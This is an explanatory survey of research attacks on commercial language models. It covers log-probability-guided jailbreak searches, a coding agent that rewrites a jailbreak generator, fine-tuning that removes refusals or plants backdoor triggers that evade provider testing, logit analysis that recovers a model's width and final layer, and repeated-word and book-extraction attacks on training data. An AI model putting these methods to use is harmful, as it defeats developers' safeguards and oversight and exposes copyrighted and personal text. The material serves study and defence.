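When every attempt ends in a refusal, an attacker learns little from a judge's verdict and much more from log-probabilities. Suppose the first word of an agreeable reply has a log-probability of −12, so it appears about once in 160,000 draws. If a small change to the prompt raises this to −11, the word appears about once in 60,000. An attacker who sees only text would find refusals in both cases, but one who sees log-probabilities can measure the improvement with two queries. APIs return log-probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so the prompt must first make the word likely enough to appear in the list.

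*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used this signal in a random search that needs no gradients. The researchers, at the Swiss university EPFL, started with a handwritten template that set rules for the reply and added a suffix of 25 tokens. At each step, their program randomly changed a few neighboring tokens and kept the change if it made an agreeable first word more likely. It ran for up to 10,000 steps and could restart up to ten times. For hard requests, the search began from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

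Zou and colleagues warned that targeting only the first word of the reply can produce a suffix that makes the model abandon the request. The EPFL template probably reduces this risk because it ties the opening of the reply to the request. The EPFL team reported success on all 50 requests with both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template was enough without the search.

The search needed log-probabilities, which Claude's API did not return. On most Claude models, the team instead used prefill to write the beginning of the answer, and on Claude 3 Sonnet it reused an attack from GPT-4 Turbo. The success rate was again 100%, although on Claude 2.1 the judge counted many failures as successes.

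Hayase and colleagues (2024) proposed a related search that uses predicted probabilities, sometimes with an open model to suggest promising tokens. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the attack relied on an OpenAI setting that adds a chosen value to a token's score. An attacker could presumably raise a token's score until the token appeared among the returned log-probabilities, then subtract the known amount to recover its original value. The attack stopped working when OpenAI changed the setting so that it no longer affected the returned log-probabilities.

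JULI uses the same kind of information to alter the answer instead of the prompt. Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), at Wuhan University and Berkeley, trained a small network on 100 harmful questions and answers to adjust the target's log-probabilities. The attacker picks the next token from the adjusted values, adds it to the answer so far, sends the text back and repeats. JULI can work with the five most likely tokens at each step, whereas an earlier method needed 500, more than commercial APIs returned.

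JULI's results varied even on open models. Without using the target's weights, it scored an average of 3.05 out of 5 for harmfulness and detail on Llama 3 8B, but only 1.06 on Llama 2 7B. This form of the attack needs log-probabilities and a way to make the model continue a partly written answer (prefill). OpenAI's newest models don't return log-probabilities and Anthropic's newest no longer accept prefill, so it can't be used directly on either.

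Attackers can still get feedback from other models. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) guided its search with the average loss on three open surrogate models, which helped most on Claude and OpenAI's o1. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a black-box attack method in February 2026.

| | Suffix transfer | Attacking model | Log-probability search |
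|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights and gradients of a surrogate, GPUs, and text from the target | Text from the target, plus an attacking model and a judge | Log-probabilities from the target; JULI must also continue a partial answer |
| Queries to the target | One per finished suffix, after about 256,000 evaluations on a surrogate | PAIR: 24 to 33 per success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; TAP: 16 to 29 per request on GPT-4 models | EPFL search: up to 10,000 steps per restart; JULI: one per token |
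| Closed models tested | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM-2, Claude 1 and 2 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, PaLM-2, Gemini Pro, Claude 1 to Claude 3 Opus | EPFL search: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
| Main result | 87% on GPT-3.5 and 2% on Claude 2 with any of four suffixes | TAP: 94% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude 3 Opus | EPFL search: 100% of 50 requests on GPT-4o |
| On 2025 and 2026 models | Weak and inconsistent | Later versions such as JARGON still work | Blocked where the API hides log-probabilities |

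### Agents that rewrite the attack

In all of these methods, people design the procedure and the program only fills in the prompts. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gave this design work to a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run software. The Microsoft team used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The system needs only API access, and its two main runs cost about $116 in API fees.

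The agent may edit one file, a program that generates jailbreaks and decides which technique to use on which model. The program starts with nine known techniques. In each cycle, the agent reads the results of the previous one, forms a hypothesis about why attacks succeeded or failed, and changes the program. A separate program that the agent cannot edit then runs the new version for five minutes. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. It also keeps notes on what it has learned.

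Success counts for 60% of the score. The other 40% is split equally among the variety of the prompts, their novelty, the number of harm categories covered and the number of models broken, so that the agent doesn't just repeat one successful method. Three models, GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, judge each reply by majority vote. The team first used the StrongREJECT rubric, but it flagged many replies that discussed a harmful topic without giving any real help. A rubric focused on real assistance raised the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful from about 67% to 91%.

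To test whether rewriting the program matters, the team ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. In the later cycles, the version that could change only numerical settings averaged 46% success. The version that could also add prompt templates reached 64%, and the version that could rewrite anything reached 79%. The team tested only one model with fairly weak defenses, so the advantage might be larger or smaller on better-defended models.

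The team then collected the successful prompts from two longer runs into sets of 200. The first set, developed on models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, succeeded 40% of the time on five models not used to develop it, compared with 23% for the best existing set. The difference may be partly because developers have had time to train against published prompts. The existing sets were also fixed prompts, some of them plain harmful requests, and the team did not rerun PAIR or TAP, so the comparison does not show that an agent searches better than TAP.

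The second set, developed on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, succeeded on 12% of attempts with GPT-5.4, 27% with o4-mini and 8.5% with GPT-5.2, which the agent had not attacked. No existing set did better than 1.4% on either GPT-5 model. When the team resent the successful prompts, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

Gautam and colleagues describe the techniques behind the second set as the agent's inventions. The original nine had stalled at 1% to 2% success, and two new ones produced 97% of the jailbreaks. One teaches the target a made-up cipher within the prompt, and the other puts many harmless examples before the harmful request. Neither idea was entirely new. The cipher is a variation on the Base64 trick, and other researchers had published attacks that used many examples in 2024. The agent's instructions also included a list of techniques and hints for attacking the strongest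 models. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent can choose, combine and tune known techniques than that it can invent new ones.

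## Attacks through fine-tuning services and output probabilities

Automated searches for jailbreaks change only the prompt. A fine-tuning service lets customers change the model itself, although they never see its weights. Log-probabilities, which some of those searches used as feedback, also carry information about the model's internal design. Developers offered both features for commercial reasons, and researchers found that both gave outsiders more access than the developers had intended.

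### Why a few examples can undo refusals

Each example that a fine-tuning customer uploads pairs a request with the answer the model should give. If u₁ to u_m are the requests, a₁ to a_m the answers and θ the original weights, training looks for a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimizes

L(Δθ) = −log p(a₁ | u₁; θ + Δθ) − … − log p(a_m | u_m; θ + Δθ).

GCG minimizes the same kind of loss as fine-tuning, but it can change only a short suffix, and the attacker needs a surrogate model's gradients. In fine-tuning, the provider computes the gradients and updates the weights for the attacker.

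*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how much harm this could do. The team, from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford, fine-tuned the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 2 chat model. They sent each model 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, covering 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share that received a 5.

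| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each set of training data came with its own standing instructions to the model. The team kept each set's instructions the same before and after training, so the instructions alone can't explain the increases.

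Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The same training on Llama 2 took five updates to the weights. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe.

So few examples can be enough because safety training leaves much of a model's knowledge in place, and the examples only have to teach it to answer. They cover different subjects but all show compliance, and large models are good at learning a common pattern from a few cases. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. The spread of compliance from ten examples to 330 new requests supports this conclusion, although the team inferred it from the models' behavior and did not measure changes inside them.

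The obedience examples support the same explanation, because they contained no harmful content. They taught the model to put its user's instructions first and to open its replies with agreement. This resembles Wei and colleagues' prefix injection, except that training builds the agreeable opening into the weights. The effect took longer to appear on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the rate was only 7.3% after three passes through the ten examples but reached 87.3% after ten passes.

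### Harmless data and possible remedies

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, which developers use to make models more helpful. A company that fine-tunes a model on similar data, for example to build a homework assistant, could unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. The model may forget part of its earlier safety training as it learns the new task, or training it to be more helpful may conflict directly with its refusals. The second cause is close to Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives.

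Fine-tuning weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals, in both models and with every harmless dataset tested. On Llama 2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so.

A provider could mix refusals into a customer's training data. Qi and colleagues found that adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, even 1,000 refusals cut the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. The model never became as safe as it had been before fine-tuning.

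A provider can also test the fine-tuned model, but an attacker can train in a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on the harmful behavior. One of the team's backdoored models gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the trigger. A provider that tested it with plain requests would have found it nearly as safe as the original.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, would better resist fine-tuning attacks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on people's ratings that taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. The team, from the University of Illinois and Stanford, worked with OpenAI, which did not yet offer GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. They fine-tuned the model on 340 harmful requests paired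 with answers from a version of Llama 2 that did not refuse.

The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 56 of 59 new requests, or 94.9%, compared with four for the original GPT-4. Three of those four were borderline, such as an article promoting gambling. The 56 include answers that helped but also tried to dissuade the user.

That rate applies to requests similar to the training examples. The team also wrote 16 harder requests, and the fine-tuned model refused six of them at first. It answered those six only after several turns of conversation designed to make it more agreeable. The same approach did not get the original GPT-4 to answer.

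Fine-tuning did little damage to the model's general abilities, lowering its score by at most three percentage points on any of five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Attacks that use prompts often do more damage. Nikolić and colleagues, for example, found that jailbreaks made models worse at mathematics. The tests did not measure whether the fine-tuned model's harmful answers were correct.

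Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating their attack would cost less than $245, including $135 for writing the requests and about $63 for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure is a guess based on the price difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since OpenAI had not published a price for fine-tuning GPT-4.

### Why screening the training data is not enough

To defend against these attacks, providers run a classifier over customers' data before training and reject datasets that contain too much harmful material, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). OpenAI screened uploads in 2023, but its system did not flag any of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. A better classifier could have caught them, because GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score when the team asked it to rate them. However, GPT-4 did not flag the obedience examples.

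By late 2023, OpenAI's screening had improved in at least some cases. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's filter blocked an attempt to fine-tune GPT-4 on harmful data. Harmless datasets passed the filter, and fine-tuning on them raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. Qi and colleagues had found a much smaller increase, from 1.29 to 2.47, when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, though the two teams used different test requests. Zhan and colleagues reported that OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts after they disclosed their attack, but that their own training examples still passed.

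Attackers can also disguise harmful data. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to communicate in code and then trained it on encoded harmful examples. A classifier that looks for harmful words would miss these examples, but encoded text looks strange. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that a language model used as a monitor could easily flag it as suspicious, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode it.

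Davies and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, then showed that even a better classifier can't stop every attack if it judges each training example or reply separately, because harmful information can lie in a pattern across items that are each harmless. Their demonstration got past OpenAI's screening and stricter monitors the team had built, but it recovered only the answers to multiple-choice questions, which is far less than written instructions. A provider could instead look for patterns across many examples, but this is difficult when datasets are large and mostly harmless.

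### Jailbreak-tuning

Most of these experiments trained a model to answer harmful requests in general, but in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a particular jailbreak. They added the jailbreak to the harmful requests in the training data and used it again when they tested the model. The team came from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, and Mila, McGill and Georgia Tech. They attacked OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, three of Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. To get past the data screening at OpenAI and at Amazon, which hosted Claude's fine-tuning, they mixed the harmful examples with harmless ones. Google's service did not screen the data.

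GPT-4o scored about 0.35 on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1, after training on plain harmful examples. Adding an innocent-looking style instruction, which doesn't work as a jailbreak by itself, raised the score to at least 0.7. The strongest version, which used jailbreaks based on competing objectives, scored at least 0.8. Without fine-tuning, several well-known jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

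Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better when included in training data. An attacker could therefore test them cheaply as prompts before paying for a training job, and a developer could use the same method to decide which weaknesses to fix first. The team warned that this correlation rests on few data points, and they could not explain why including a jailbreak in the training data makes such a difference.

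A training job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. In some cases, newer models were more vulnerable than older ones. Murphy and colleagues concluded that companies should assume any fine-tunable model comes with an "evil twin" that is equally capable but willing to do anything. The evidence for willingness is strong, but the evidence for equal capability is weaker because it comes from MMLU, a general knowledge test on which three of four OpenAI models kept roughly their original scores and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a confident but wrong answer can still score highly.

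### Why output probabilities reveal a model's width

Output probabilities pose a different risk because they can expose part of the model itself. Just before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list, d, is the model's width. Developers often keep the width secret because it roughly indicates the model's size.

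To get a score for every token in the vocabulary, the model multiplies the hidden state h by a fixed matrix W:

z = W h.

W has one row for each token and d columns. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while the width d is only a few thousand, so the model produces a long list of scores from a much shorter list of numbers. The lists of scores can therefore vary in at most d independent ways, however many prompts an outsider sends.

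For example, in a toy model with four tokens and a width of two, the rows of W could be (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. The table gives the scores for three prompts.

| Prompt | Hidden state | Scores for A, B, C, D | Scores for B, C, D minus the score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 | 1, 2, −1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 | −2, 1, 2 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 5 | −3, −1, 3 |

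An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that the third list equals the second minus the first. Every further prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists, so the outsider can conclude that the width is two without knowing W or any hidden state. If the width were three, the fourth list would normally be the first that is a combination of earlier ones.

In general, let Q be the matrix whose columns are the score lists for n prompts. Then Q = W H, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of Q, which is the number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed d. If W has rank d, as it almost always does, the rank of Q equals d once the outsider has sent enough varied prompts.

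APIs return log-probabilities rather than scores, but the argument still works. The log-probability of a token is its score minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for every token in a given list, so it cancels when the outsider subtracts one token's log-probability from another's. The last column of the table shows these differences, and the third row still equals the second minus the first.

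OpenAI's API also limited outsiders by returning log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But an outsider could add a known amount to the scores of four tokens at a time, enough to bring them into the top five, and then subtract that amount to compare each token with the most likely one. At four tokens per query, scoring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries. Finding just the model's width, d, takes fewer queries because it requires scores for only slightly more than d tokens.

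Real outputs also contain rounding errors, so the later lists never exactly match a combination of the earlier ones. Researchers therefore compute singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The first d values are large and the rest are close to zero, so researchers can find the width by counting the values before the sudden drop.

### What the two teams recovered

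Two teams published this idea independently in March 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) came from researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities, including ETH Zurich. They first tested the method on six open models whose widths were public. Its estimates were off by at most one for five of them. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, it estimated 757 instead of 768, and the team showed that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions.

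They then attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
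| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team recovered the final layer, the matrix W, for ada and babbage. They chose not to recover it for the other three models, to protect the weights. After the team aligned the recovered values with the real ones, the error was below 0.0007. For comparison, randomly chosen weights gave an error of about 0.02 on the open models.

The alignment was necessary because outputs alone cannot fully determine W. For any invertible d × d matrix G, W h equals (W G)(G⁻¹ h), so a model with final layer W G and hidden states G⁻¹ h would give the same outputs. The attack recovers W G for some unknown G. To measure the error, the researchers had to compare their result with the real weights, which an ordinary attacker would not have.

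In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta of the University of Southern California estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 lists of output probabilities collected in February 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which would suggest a width in that range. The team instead guessed 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and because faulty outputs can only make the measured width too large. About 500 corrupted lists would account for the difference.

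This guess is less certain than the measurement behind it, because not every OpenAI model has a width that is a power of two. Carlini and colleagues' results include babbage-002, which has a confirmed width of 1,536. Even if OpenAI had released the withheld GPT-3.5 figures, they would not have settled the matter, since they belong to different versions. The USC team also reasoned that a model of width 4,096 would probably use about seven billion parameters at a time, as other models of that width do, but acknowledged that the total could be much higher if OpenAI's model activates only some of its parameters for each token.

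The researchers put the cost of their method at under $1,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, but the cost depends on the version of the method. OpenAI's API returned slightly different outputs for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They estimated that mapping the full range of outputs would cost about $2,700 with an algorithm that allows for these differences, compared with about $500 if the outputs were consistent.

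Neither team obtained anything close to a working copy of a model. In the smallest Llama, an open model with seven billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, the final layer contains about 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below it, because those layers are nonlinear and the rank argument depends on a simple matrix multiplication. They found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, but they were the first to show that an outsider could recover exact information about a commercial model's weights.

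The two teams disagreed about what companies should do. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw and proposed defenses, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after hearing from them. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call it a feature, because the set of outputs a model can produce works like a signature that customers could use to check which model a company was really running. If the outputs changed but the signature did not, the company had probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If both changed, it had probably updated the whole model or replaced it.

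### What remains available in 2026

OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, but customers will be able to use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on January 14, so a version of one of these fine-tuned on the last possible day would run for about a week. OpenAI's public documentation has not listed the GPT-5 models as available for fine-tuning.

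Murphy and colleagues also experimented with fine-tuning services from companies other than OpenAI, and OpenAI's withdrawal does not close the services that Google and Amazon offered in 2025. OpenAI's restrictions reduce the number of people who can attempt an attack but do not make its models any harder to retrain.

Log-probabilities are now available only for requests that don't use reasoning, but hiding them does not necessarily hide the model's width. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider who can still raise and lower tokens' scores can work out the differences between those scores from which token the model chooses, at roughly ten times the cost. Removing the ability to change scores would be more effective, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers also use that feature to block unwanted words and control the format of answers.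 OpenAI still offers it but no longer lets it affect the returned log-probabilities, which blocks the cheap version of the 2024 attack.

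## Extracting training text from commercial models

Language models memorize some of their training text, and outsiders can sometimes make a commercial model reproduce it. The reproduced text may be a stranger's phone number or most of a copyrighted novel. Training sets are usually secret, so someone who obtains a passage that looks memorized can't simply search them for it.

### Proving that a passage is training text

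Nasr and colleagues distinguish extractable memorization, which an outsider can expose without the training set, from discoverable memorization. A model has discoverably memorized a string if it produces the string when prompted with the words that come just before it in the training set, so testing for this requires some of the training data.

Earlier studies had found that many models discoverably memorize about 1% of their training data. Extraction attacks seemed to recover far less. In the best-known attack, researchers verified only about 600 passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, because they had to check each candidate by hand with Google searches.

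Nasr and colleagues suspected the attack worked better than anyone had been able to confirm. They repeated it on nine open models with public training sets, so a program could check the output for copied text. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had generated a billion tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was copied training text. A much longer run on GPT-Neo 6B recovered 35% of the passages that an earlier test had identified as discoverably memorized.

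The team used their nine terabytes of public text, merged from four existing collections, as a substitute for ChatGPT's training set. They counted output as memorized if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens, about 38 words, that appeared word for word in the collection. They excluded repetitive strings such as lists of numbers. To choose the threshold, they looked for overlaps between existing training data and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. Building a searchable index and running all the study's comparisons took three weeks on a cloud machine with 176 processor cores.

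### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

The Wikipedia attack barely worked on ChatGPT, because a chat model replies to a snippet instead of continuing it. The team asked ChatGPT to repeat random snippets and then continue them, but only 0.02% of the resulting 50 million tokens were part of a match. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that is not conversational.

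The team then found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it diverge, or stop behaving like a chat assistant. It repeated the word several hundred times, then switched to other text, most of which was nonsense but some of which came directly from the training data. The team obtained its 10,000 passages this way for $200, or about two cents each.

Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters. The longest, a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000. Other passages included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, computer code and a bitcoin address. The team also examined 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. It confirmed that 16.9% of them contained personal information that also appeared in the nine-terabyte collection.

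The paper's abstract reports that the attack released training text at 150 times the rate of a model "behaving properly". The comparison is actually with the unsuccessful snippet attack, so the rate rose from 0.02% of the output to about 3%. Nobody measured the rate in ordinary conversations. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a web post that accompanied the paper, gives a figure of over 5% for the strongest configuration.

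Only words that ChatGPT processes as a single token caused it to diverge, and some of these words produced training text more than 100 times as often as others. The attack did not work on any other commercial model the team tried in 2023.

### Estimating what a larger budget would recover

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If they mark N fish and later catch K, of which L have marks, the estimate is NK/L. With 100 marked fish and 10 marks in a second catch of 50, the estimate is 500. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Models produce some memorized strings far more often than others, so the same few keep turning up and the method underestimates how many strings a model has memorized.

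Nasr and colleagues instead used a Good-Turing estimator, which accounts for how often each string has appeared. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that the next draw is new as the share of draws so far that produced a string seen exactly once. More than 93% of the passages from ChatGPT had appeared once and 4% had appeared twice, so by this rule roughly four out of five further memorized passages would have been new. The researchers simulated further draws one at a time, updating the counts after each, and estimated that ChatGPT had memorized at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences.

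They thought even this figure was much too low. The estimator needed 500 million memorized examples to become accurate on GPT-Neo 6B, and they had collected less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT.

Their larger estimate, about a gigabyte of text, came from comparing ChatGPT with GPT-Neo 6B. ChatGPT was producing new memorized sequences faster than any public model they had studied. If its output of new sequences slowed down in the same way as GPT-Neo 6B's, the total would reach hundreds of millions of sequences. But the team knew neither ChatGPT's size nor its training data, so they had little basis for assuming that the two models would follow similar curves. The $200 attack had recovered only several megabytes, so the estimate is a few hundred times larger than what they observed. An attacker could also collect the rest only if OpenAI left the weakness open long enough.

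Both estimates also miss some training text, because they count only text in the nine-terabyte collection. The team searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150, compared with 70 in the collection. The manual search accepted near-matches, which may account for part of the difference.

### Why repetition might release training text

Nasr and colleagues suggest that a long run of one token resembles the special token that separates documents in training data. Developers join many documents into one sequence with this special token between them, which teaches the model to ignore everything before it. OpenAI prevents customers from inserting the special token, but repeating another token may have a similar effect, causing the model to ignore the conversation and start a new document.

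The researchers tested this idea on Llama 7B, an open model that also diverges. As a word was repeated, part of the model's internal state quickly became similar to its state at the start of a document. Random text did not have this effect. This is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT, because Llama 7B did not output training text when it diverged.

The explanation also doesn't account for why the word must be a single token. On gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the probability of repeating a one-token word fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions. The team could not explain the difference.

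*Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) found that a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about what comes next came before memorized text appeared, and it introduced attacks that deliberately increase that uncertainty. This may be compatible with the new-document explanation, since a model at the start of a document has little information from which to predict the next word. But if raising uncertainty is enough, repetition is just one way to do it, and blocking repeated words would not prevent the others.

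Neither account explains why ChatGPT had memorized so much. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained it on the same data many times. In their tests on smaller models, more passes through the data made more of it extractable.

### Extraction through fine-tuning

In their web post, the researchers pointed out that a developer could easily filter out prompts that repeat a word, but that the memorized text would still be in the model. They had already found evidence that such text was easy to miss. They gave ChatGPT the 1,000 longest passages it had revealed, without the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to finish them. It produced the exact ending only 3.5% of the time, while the less conversational gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so 75% of the time. Both models had evidently memorized many of the same passages, but chat training made ChatGPT unlikely to continue them when asked.

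Fine-tuning can reverse that effect. In a later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) added an attack that fine-tuned ChatGPT to complete text, the task it had learned before it became a chat assistant. They also extended the divergence attack from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini. In total, they recovered thousands of training examples.

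An attacker who makes a model diverge has little control over which passages it outputs, but one who has fine-tuned it to complete text can supply the beginning of a particular document and try to recover the rest. The fine-tuning attack therefore poses a greater risk to anyone whose document is in the training set. The fine-tuning examples need not contain anything harmful, so a provider that screens uploads only for harmful content would have no obvious reason to reject them. OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning should eventually block this attack on its models, but extracting books requires only ordinary text access.

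### Recovering whole books

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The Stanford and Yale team ran the experiments in August and September 2025.

The researchers began by giving the model a few words from the opening of a book and asking it to continue word for word. They went on only if an unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the short passage that should have come next. They then kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until the model refused or signaled the end of the book, or until they reached a query limit.

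Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used Best-of-N, an existing jailbreak that randomly changes the instruction's spelling, capitalization and word order until a version works. They allowed up to 10,000 versions per book, and GPT-4.1 often needed 10 to 1,000 times as many as Claude.

To measure the result, they compared the output with the book and joined matching runs of words separated by only small differences. They then discarded every run shorter than 100 words and divided the number of matching words in the remaining runs by the length of the book. The method misses passages that appear out of order. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

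| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, so these figures do not rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1's total is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. It sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier, so the refusal does not show that it had memorized only one chapter.

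The researchers could start extracting text from Gemini without a jailbreak. In early runs, however, a filter against reciting copyrighted material cut off Gemini's output after several requests, and they had to change their settings and wording to get around it.

*Harry Potter* was among the most successful cases. Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32% of three other books. Most attempts on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the team mainly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized heavily. None of the four models got past the opening test with *The Duchess War*. A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text, as with Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which came to about 3,700 words.

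The cost depended mainly on the model. For the four books with published costs, continuing the text cost between $55 and $135 per book on Claude and at most $2.44 on Gemini. These figures exclude the jailbreak attempts, which the team describes as cheap, and the early experiments to find good settings.

### Whether the matches are just common text

A model could plausibly match a few words of a source without having memorized it, but not passages as long as those in these studies. Nasr and colleagues required a match of 50 tokens, twice the longest chance overlap in the news articles, and Ahmed and colleagues required 100 words. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and every model failed the opening test. One novel is a small control group, but chance is not a credible explanation for a match of several thousand words.

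It is harder to tell where the model learned the text. A famous paragraph could come from a review that quotes it, and even an entire novel could come from an unauthorized copy on a website. Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim only that the extracted passages were in the training data, not the whole books. The exceptions are the four books they recovered almost completely from Claude.

Much of the text ChatGPT revealed was also of little value to an attacker. It included software licenses, lists of countries and other standard text found on many websites, which models memorize more readily because it appears often in their training data. The verification method can confirm only text that is already in a public collection, so it could not have shown whether ChatGPT had also memorized private documents. The personal details were in public collections too, although the people concerned may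 not have expected a chatbot to repeat them.

### What attacks reveal about ordinary use

The ChatGPT results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive memorized text. According to the researchers' post, a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week, yet apparently no one had noticed that it could release training data so often. A few people had independently discovered the repeated-word trick in August 2023, but they did not realize that the strange output was training text.

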